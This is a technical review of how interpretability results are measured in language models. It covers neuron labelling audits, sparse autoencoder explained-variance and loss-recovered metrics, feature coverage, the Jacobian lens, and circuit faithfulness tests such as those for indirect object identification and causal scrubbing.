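| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The two that together work best | 0.65 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Removing the neurons together shows that the group has this role, but removing them one at a time would suggest that none of them does, because the remaining neurons make up for each loss. Another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, lacks this spare capacity, and removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

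### Who decides

The 2023 rubric result depends on the judgement of one co-author, who scored 412 bands from 162 neurons and features without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The rubric covered confidence in the explanation, its specificity, and whether the activations and output weights fitted it. The sample was small because the scoring was slow.

Automated judges can cover far more neurons than people can, but they make systematic mistakes. Cammarata looked into the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated roles and found that many were cases where the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it considered only the text before each activation. This kind of error makes neurons seem to have more unrelated roles than they do.

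Judges can also be too generous. Let $T$ be the true share of neurons with one job, $s$ the share of these that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of the other neurons that the judge wrongly accepts. The measured share is

$$m = sT + f(1-T), \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of all neurons as having one job, including 98 percent of those that really do. If it wrongly accepts 20 percent of the others, the true share is about 90 percent. The true share falls to 83 percent if it wrongly accepts half of the others, and to 56 percent if it wrongly accepts 80 percent. Some judges are this lenient, as in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, where annotators saw a pattern in most sets of top examples even for random directions.

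### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

The table sets the three results side by side.

| Source | Model | Unit | Activations considered | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model with 512 neurons | Neuron | Whole range | Annotator's rubric | Median of 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Mixture of strongest and random passages | Whether a description predicts activations | About 1.7% |
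| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Pole | Above a chosen cut-off | Whether the pole has one main job | About 90% |

The test changed at least as much as the model did. A neuron can have one clear role and still fail OpenAI's test if the description is poor, or if nobody can predict how strongly the neuron will fire. The count also depends on the threshold. About five times as many neurons passed on the most generous measure as had a description scoring at least 0.8.

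Models have probably changed too. The best evidence in Cammarata's essay comes from InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Retraining the original design still produced messy deep layers, so better tools can't be the whole explanation. This result from an image model doesn't show that language models improved by a similar amount between 2023 and 2026.

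Tools have improved as well. OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description from examples, while Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. Someone could apply the 2023 rubric to Qwen3-32B and the 2026 audit to GPT-2 XL to find out how much each change contributed. Without such a comparison, the rise to 90 percent doesn't measure how much more interpretable neural networks have become.

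Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and puts little weight on the number. It varies with the cut-off and the definition of a job, as well as with a neuron's depth in the model and how many small circuits it takes part in. The essay recommends treating a single "cleanliness" score as a rough guide, and includes one mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. It also reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, and little difference between dense models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

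### Goodfire's November 2026 paper

Tigges and colleagues followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They looked for three results that would count against using neurons as units of analysis: neurons might rarely play an identifiable role on their own, fire strongly on inputs too varied for a short description, or behave in ways their descriptions fail to predict.

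For each token, the model's router selects a few experts in every layer, which together have 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9 percent. If the loss started at 2.00, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. The average change is small, but the errors on a few tokens could still be large.

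The experiment supports the decision to focus on strong activations, but it doesn't test whether each neuron has one role. The analysis of modes does, but it supports a weaker claim than the essay's 90 percent. "A majority" could be anything over half, and it includes neurons with minor additional modes. The researchers also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

One of the researchers' three tests of the written descriptions was to tell a neuron's passages from random text. Accuracy was 95 percent, but this is easier than telling them from similar passages. In another test, a language model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, though this wouldn't reveal a second role missing from a description.

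The remaining test comes closest to measuring how much of a neuron's effect its description captures. The researchers removed a neuron, replaced its strong activations with values a model had estimated from the description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. They report that it repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired under the test's conditions. Suppose removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair recovers 0.008. Estimated values that recover 0.0058 would score 73 percent but repair only 58 percent of the total damage. The test also covers only strong activations, so it doesn't show how well the descriptions account for weaker ones.

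### A smaller share but more neurons

On 28 November, inneratom-ai replied with their tests of 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts. The tests allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9 percent, Goodfire's figure. In all four dense families, the larger models needed more neurons per token.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
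| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Within each family, the share of neurons kept fell as models grew, but the number kept rose because the total number of neurons grew faster, by 36-fold across Gemma 3. Explaining the same percentage can therefore leave many more neurons unexplained in a larger model. If 90 percent of the neurons kept on a token had a known role in both the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, about 1,400 would lack one in the smallest and about 28,600 in the largest.

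inneratom-ai also objected to what Goodfire had left out of its population. Besides the experts chosen by the router, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Goodfire left it intact without counting it. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent. These figures imply that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons in each layer:

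$$\frac{320 + 500}{4{,}096 + 500} \approx 18\%$$

Some of the 500 will be only weakly active, so keeping them all is wasteful. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together and kept the strongest, 12 percent were enough to stay within the same loss limit. This is the fairest figure to compare with other models, because the same rule applies to every neuron.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose it sends only computer code to one expert, and a neuron there fires on any bracket. The neuron will look specific to brackets in code, but only because it never receives other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself,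 so the result may differ there.

None of this refutes the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a model could need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token and each could still have a clear label. The reply is an objection to inferring simplicity from a small share. inneratom-ai say that a separate labelling study will test the 90 percent claim.

### How few neurons a single task needs

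A model needs far fewer neurons for one narrow behaviour. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured its preference for "are" over "is". They used 300 pairs to rank the neurons by estimated importance and 40 others to test the selection. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With a better ranking method, about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

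OLMo 7B, a model of similar size, needs about 105,000 neurons per token in inneratom-ai's test, roughly a thousand times as many as the grammar circuit. Much of the difference comes from how the tests are set up. The grammar test measures only the model's preference between two verbs in sentences built from templates, and it replaces the other neurons with their averages, which preserves whatever is common to all the sentences. The general test sets the missing neurons to zero and requires good predictions on ordinary text. Arora and colleagues also count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so their totals can include the same neuron more than once.

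Shilov and colleagues tried to find such small groups without choosing the tasks in advance. For each of ten million prompts, they recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then grouped neurons that often appeared together and tested the groups on another ten million prompts. A group counted as explaining a layer's contribution to a prediction if it met two conditions. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and removing the layer's other neurons, except those important on many prompts, had to change it little. The share of prompts explained depends heavily on the rule for what counts as explained.

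| Rule | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer explained, by up to 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| The same, with up to 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least four layers, up to 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers, up to 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, random baseline | 3% |

The 10.3 percent also combines six searches that divided the neurons into coarser or finer groups, and no single search covered more than 5.7 percent of the prompts. For the prompts that pass, the explanation covers only the contributions of certain layers, not the whole prediction. The researchers looked only at the last position in each prompt, so they would miss a group that works across several positions. The method may have missed small groups in the other 89.7 percent of prompts.

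Shilov and colleagues also had a language model sort the groups from one of the searches by what they do. Grammar groups made up only 2.9 percent of the total but accounted for 15.3 percent of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. Groups for topics such as football made up 9 percent and accounted for 3 percent of those prompts. Labeling a grammar group would therefore explain far more prompts, on average, than labeling a topic group, although each adds one to a plain count.

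A model can also recognise something for which it has no single neuron, so researchers could label every neuron correctly and still have no label for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases. The best neuron for each phrase separated texts with the phrase from texts without it with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But these neurons almost never activated most strongly on the phrase itself, whereas transcoder features did so for 75.6 percent of the phrases.

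## Measuring how much of a model's internal activity a dictionary captures

Researchers don't need to label the features in a learned dictionary to measure how much of a layer's activity it reproduces. They can compare the activation $x$ at each token with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, or run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measure how much worse its predictions become.

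### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0.

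Some papers use a slightly different formula. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a model trained on the board game Othello, replaces the average squared error with the variance of the error, which ignores any error that is the same at every token. Suppose an activation is a single number that is 2 half the time and 6 the other half, and the dictionary reconstructs these values as 3 and 7. The average squared error is 1 and the variance of the activation is 4, so the usual formula gives 75 percent. The variance-based formula gives 100 percent because the error is always 1.

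A high score is also easier to get with a larger dictionary or more active features per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time but reveal no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial when the number of active features approaches the number of dimensions in the activations. An explained variance of 80 percent therefore means little unless researchers also report the dictionary's width and how many features are active per token. Even then, a high score doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features, since dictionaries have explained 71 percent of the variance in data with known features while recovering few of them.

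### Loss recovered

Because a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss what the model uses, researchers also measure loss recovered, which tests the effect on the model's predictions. They replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, measure the loss, and compare it with the loss when they remove the layer's activations altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{dictionary}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

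A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as before, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the baseline. A reconstruction worse than the baseline scores below 0, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.35 with a dictionary inserted, 10.0 with the layer set to zero and 5.0 with the layer set to its mean. The dictionary recovers 6.65 of the 7 points of loss added by zeroing the layer, and 1.65 of the 2 points added by setting it to its mean. The last column adds a much worse dictionary, which raises the loss to 5.5.

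| Baseline | Baseline loss | Recovered at a loss of 3.35 | Recovered at a loss of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer set to zero | 10.0 | 95% | 64% |
| Layer set to its mean | 5.0 | 82.5% | −25% |

Using the worse dictionary's reconstruction harms the model's performance more than inserting the same average vector at every token, yet the dictionary still scores 64 percent when the baseline is a zeroed layer. Zeroing is a very weak baseline in the residual stream because it deletes everything the model has computed up to that point.

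Reporting the three losses would avoid the problem, but a difference in loss is hard to interpret. In the example, the rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.35 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token from 5.0 to 3.5 percent, a fall of about 30 percent.

Gao and colleagues suggested estimating how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as one with a dictionary inserted. They inserted a dictionary of 16 million features at one layer of GPT-4. The dictionary recovered 98.2 percent of the loss compared with zeroing the layer, but GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute.

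Both figures can be true because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that zeroing the layer raises the loss by 10 and that a tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 0.18. A score of 98.2 percent then leaves a gap of 0.18, which is as much as the loss would rise if the model were trained with a tenth of the compute. This doesn't mean that the dictionary captures 10 percent of what GPT-4 does. The comparison is also hard to repeat, because it needs a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute.

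Gao and colleagues found that, for dictionaries with the same number of active features, the loss improved smoothly as reconstruction improved. This pattern did not always hold when they changed the number of active features after training, so explained variance isn't always a reliable substitute for measuring the loss.

### One direction can supply most of the variance

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Delisle and Tan, identifies a more serious problem with explained variance. At a few tokens, many language models produce activations that are enormous in a few dimensions and mostly independent of the text. Attention heads use these tokens as somewhere to direct attention. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these activations caused 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance to lie along a single direction.

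If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the total unexplained share is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{direction}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

where each $U$ is the share of variance left unexplained in that part. Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so its term is close to zero. In GPT-2, $w$ is about 0.97. A dictionary that misses 14 percent of everything else therefore misses only 0.4 percent in total, and can report 99.6 percent explained. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

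Which tokens researchers include can matter as much as which dictionary they use. In Llama-3.1-8B, the huge activations occur mainly at the start of the text, and leaving out the first position reduces the main direction's share from 97 to 3 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7 percent even without the first position.

Delisle and Tan also tested public dictionaries. For each one, they divided the share of activity left unexplained outside the main direction by the share left unexplained overall. A ratio near 1 means the reported figure is also roughly accurate for the activity outside that direction.

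| Public dictionaries | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all activations | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, largest activations removed | about 1.03 |

At a ratio of 2.1, a dictionary that explained 90 percent of the total variance would explain 79 percent of the variance outside the main direction. At a ratio of 98.8, one that explained 99.7 percent of the total would explain about 70 percent outside the main direction. Qwen Scope removed the largest activations before training, so the last row is closer to its intended use. Removing only about 0.8 percent of activations in the test brought the ratio down to almost 1. OpenAI's figure also depends on preprocessing, because its software rescales every activation to the same length. Without this step, the ratio for the same GPT-2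 dictionary is 10.9.

These ratios can be used to correct a reported figure, but not to rank the dictionaries by quality. Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries, with 64 active features per token, failed to explain 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction. Handling that direction separately and training the dictionary on the rest reduced the unexplained share by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested.

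*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the broadest public collections of dictionaries, covering every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The dictionaries have between 16,000 and a million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active per token, so a single explained-variance figure for the whole collection would mean little. The researchers trained some dictionaries further, penalising changes in the model's predictions as well as reconstruction error, so that the features capture more of what the model uses.

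### The unexplained remainder

Researchers sometimes call the activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct "dark matter". If it consisted only of features the dictionary was too small to include, a large enough dictionary would capture it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by trying to predict the unreconstructed activity from the original activation.

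The prediction of the error was linear, meaning that it multiplied the activation by one fixed matrix. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the dictionary has learned a feature for only the first. The error is then always the second number, which a matrix can copy exactly. An error that depends on the product of the two numbers would be much harder to predict this way. A linearly predictable error therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing whole directions.

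Engels and colleagues studied public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct. About half of the reconstruction error could be predicted linearly from the activation, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent across dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, and the activation accounted for 70 to 95 percent of the variation in size.

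As dictionaries grew wider, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. In the middle layers the researchers examined most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as long as the number of active features did. Suppose a dictionary leaves 22 percent of the variance unexplained, of which 12 points are linearly predictable and 10 are not. A wider dictionary might reduce the 12 points to 5, leaving 15 percent unexplained. If the pattern continued, no dictionary of this kind could explain more than 90 percent of the variance. In some other layers the unpredictable part also fell a little, but the researchers had too few dictionaries to be sure.

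Gao and colleagues had already found signs of such a limit in GPT-4. Their results fitted a curve much better when it included an error that widening the dictionary doesn't remove. With $k$ active features, this error is

$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

as a share of the variance, after rescaling every activation to the same length. It comes to about 20 percent for 32 active features and 18 percent for 128. This describes the dictionaries that their training method produces. It doesn't contradict the infinitely wide dictionary that reconstructs everything, because training may never find that solution. They suggested that the activations might contain structure of another kind, or noise.

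The unpredictable part of the error still affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also trained a new dictionary on each part. The dictionary for the unpredictable part left 59 percent of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and descriptions of its features were about 5 percentage points less accurate. This fits the idea that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small and come from a single original dictionary.

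Larger dictionaries had lower average error, but their error tended to be highest on the same tokens as that of smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's error at each token by the same constant predicted much of the variation in a larger dictionary's error.

Using an existing dictionary better didn't help much either. A slower method for choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent, but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Dictionaries for earlier parts of the model predicted up to about 10 percent of the error. Researchers who trace how a model produced a single answer can't drop the unexplained part, so they include it as error nodes. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), these nodes represent whatever the transcoders miss.

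### How many known concepts have a feature

Explained variance barely measures whether a dictionary captures rare concepts. If a feature for one London borough fires on one token in ten million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens, adding it to a dictionary would raise the explained variance by about 0.000001 percentage points. Researchers can check for such concepts by listing things the model demonstrably knows and counting how many have a feature in the dictionary.

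In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each dictionary explained at least 65 percent of the variance in that layer's activity, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that were most active on the last token. Claude described what made each feature fire, and a person judged whether the description identified that specific concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count, while "mid-20th century physicists" would be too general.

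Claude could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs.

Researchers then checked whether the dictionary had features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text similar to the dictionary's training data. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its name's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fired.

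| Dictionary | Features that fired in 10 million tokens | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. A larger dictionary helps only if its added features fire, and about 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never did. The frequencies are approximate because the researchers searched for names as plain text. A search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

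The rule might reflect the dictionary's training data or Claude's. The two sets of text were so similar that the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the dictionary's data matters more, researchers could add text to it about the subjects they care about. If Claude's data matters more, adding that text may help less, because Claude may not represent rare concepts in a way that the dictionary can capture.

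The reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. The test could also miss a feature that was sixth most active, had a poor description, or belonged to another layer. The 60 percent is therefore the share of boroughs for which this search found a dedicated feature. Claude may represent others in ways the search couldn't detect.

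Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude contains and did not know how to tell whether they had found them all. They thought the total was probably orders of magnitude larger than the number they had found. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training Claude did.

### How much activity the Jacobian lens reaches

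Researchers can also measure the share of a model's activity captured by directions that don't come from a trained dictionary, such as those of the Jacobian lens, which has one direction per vocabulary token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked how much of Claude's activity these directions account for.

In one study, researchers approximated each activation as a sum of lens directions, adding directions until the next one helped less than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 directions in the middle layers. They then measured how much more variance these directions explained than the same number drawn from a random set. For example, if lens directions explained 14 percent of the variance and random ones explained 6 percent, the difference would be 8 percentage points. The difference never exceeded 10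 percentage points in the layers they measured.

The researchers conclude that the lens cannot read most of the activity. Only a small fraction of Claude's sparse autoencoder features pointed in directions similar to the lens directions. The others mostly tracked low-level features of processing, such as syntax and bookkeeping, which fits the finding that Claude can do much of its routine text processing without the lens directions. When the researchers removed the most active lens directions, Claude's accuracy on questions that need several steps of unstated reasoning fell close to zero at the heaviest setting. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

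The activity outside the lens includes syntax, but also most of what distinguishes one concept from another. Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each of many concepts, using averaging to remove what Claude's activations had in common when it was asked about different things. Lens directions typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of these vectors.

The small part of the concept vectors that the lens could read had most of the effect on what Claude reported. The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Using only this part, they got the new word into Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they used the rest at the same strength. The rest had no effect when they prevented it from influencing the lens directions in later layers.

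*J-Space* distinguishes a share of variance from a share of the model's dimensions or information. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction out of 3,584 accounts for 99.9 percent of the variance but carries little information about the text. If Claude had a similar direction, the lens could describe nearly everything else and still account for under 1 percent of the total variance.

The limit of a tenth also applies only to this lens. In some layers, the next MLP block amplified the sparse autoencoder features that best matched the lens even more than it amplified the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the lens captures only part of what Claude can report, so a better lens might capture more of the activity.

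## Measuring how much of a behaviour a circuit explains

A dictionary can reproduce most of a layer's activity without showing which parts of the model produce a particular behaviour. To find those parts, circuit researchers choose a narrow task, propose a set of components that carries it out, replace the activations of all other components, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

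The best-studied circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first described it. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

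### The 26 heads

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this procedure.

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" with the name before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
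| Induction | 4 | Find the first "John" in another way, using the previous-token heads' marks |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass this information on and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles varies. When the researchers passed a name through a name mover's weights, the five tokens that the head promoted most included that name over 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. They had planned further checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads but ran out of time.

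Each head belongs to the circuit only at a particular position in the sentence, so the circuit contains 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs. That figure excludes the MLP blocks, which the researchers left running throughout. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The explanation therefore depends on a large part of the model that it assigns no role.

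### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over prompts that use the same template but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The average preserves the fact that a name should come next but not which name. If $F(C)$ is the average logit difference with only the circuit intact and $F(M)$ is the full model's, faithfulness requires a small value of

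$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13 percent of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for finding the name, and either is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. The test for completeness is to remove the same set of components $K$ from both the circuit and the full model, and it requires a small value of

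$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

for every $K$ within the circuit. If $K$ is the whole of the circuit that the researcher found, nothing remains of the explanation, but the model still answers correctly using the other one.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole types of head. But when they built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. The sets built this way mixed several types of head, and the researchers couldn't say what they had in common.

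Minimality requires every component $v$ to matter, at least after the removal of some other set $K$:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

should be large for some choice of $K$. The set $K$ is necessary because a backup component looks useless until the component it backs up is gone. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value, which is a low bar. Other published circuits contain parts that do even less. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found two that could lose 20 percent of their connections with little effect.

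Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative or backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by that measure it was at least as good as the full circuit. It was less complete than the full circuit when they removed random sets of heads or whole types of head, although the worst sets were about equally bad for both circuits.

The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. They concede that someone could have thought of these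 prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Testing the roles as well as the list

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality test which components belong to the circuit but not what each one does. Swapping the descriptions of the duplicate-token heads and the name movers in the table would leave all three scores unchanged. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a stricter test that also covers what each component does.

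The researcher first states which components matter and what property of the input each one represents. The procedure then replaces each component's activation with one from a randomly chosen input that has the same property. Suppose a model reads three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A detects whether the first is above 3, component B detects whether the second is, and component D combines their outputs to detect whether either is. On the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure could take A's activation from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3, and B's from (1, 9, 2), because 9 is too. Components that supposedly don't matter get activations from any input. The procedure makes all these replacements together, working back from the output. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

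Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers first claimed that the answer comes from three heads. Two check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks the nesting. Two further claims described how the heads make these checks. Testing the first claim together with the second recovered 88 percent of the model's performance, compared with 84 percent for the first and third, and 72 percent for all three. Each added detail allows more replacements, and the test of the full hypothesis mixed activations from up to 51 inputs. A vague explanation can therefore score higher than a detailed one, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which claims were tested.

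The researchers also tested the usual two-head account of how a model continues repeated phrases. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35 percent of the model's performance on text where the mechanism was likely to help. When they allowed information to flow through several more paths, the figure rose to 86 percent.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer. One of the researchers later wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He or she suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

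### How the ablation changes the score

The choice of ablation affects simpler scores too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the IOI circuit. The score rose substantially when they replaced the signals on individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they used an activation from another prompt instead of an average (resampling), or when they ablated at every position in the sentence.

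The version that uses connections at specific positions matches the original hypothesis best, but its median score was well above 100 percent. A circuit scores above 100 percent when it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, which can happen if the ablation removes influences against that name.

The score even depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100 percent, while averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, some of which scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model's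 own logit difference is close to zero.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Setting a head's output to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that information. If the output is instead replaced with its average over prompts with three names, that information is kept, and the circuit only has to determine which name is correct.

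They demonstrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, where the correct circuit is known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. It belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, because resampling replaces the positions with identical ones. Three automated methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers judged them by resampling, the ablation they were designed to use.

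Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the IOI circuit again with a normalised score:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, where the ablation replaces every component it applies to. The same 26 heads scored 0.956 with averages, 0.644 with resampling and 0.906 with constants the researchers trained to do as little damage as possible. One likely reason for the low score under resampling is that an activation from a single prompt carries information about particular wrong names, which averaging mostly cancels out.

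### A benchmark for finding circuits

A fair comparison of circuit-finding methods therefore needs a fixed ablation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that pairs each prompt with fixed altered versions and takes the replacement activations from them. It covers four main models and four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions from the ARC test.

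MIB uses the normalised score $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's connections, and combines the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is a circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, so higher is better. CMD measures distance from the model's behaviour, so zero is best. A circuit with a score of 1.4 raises CPR, but for CMD it is as bad as one that scores 0.6.

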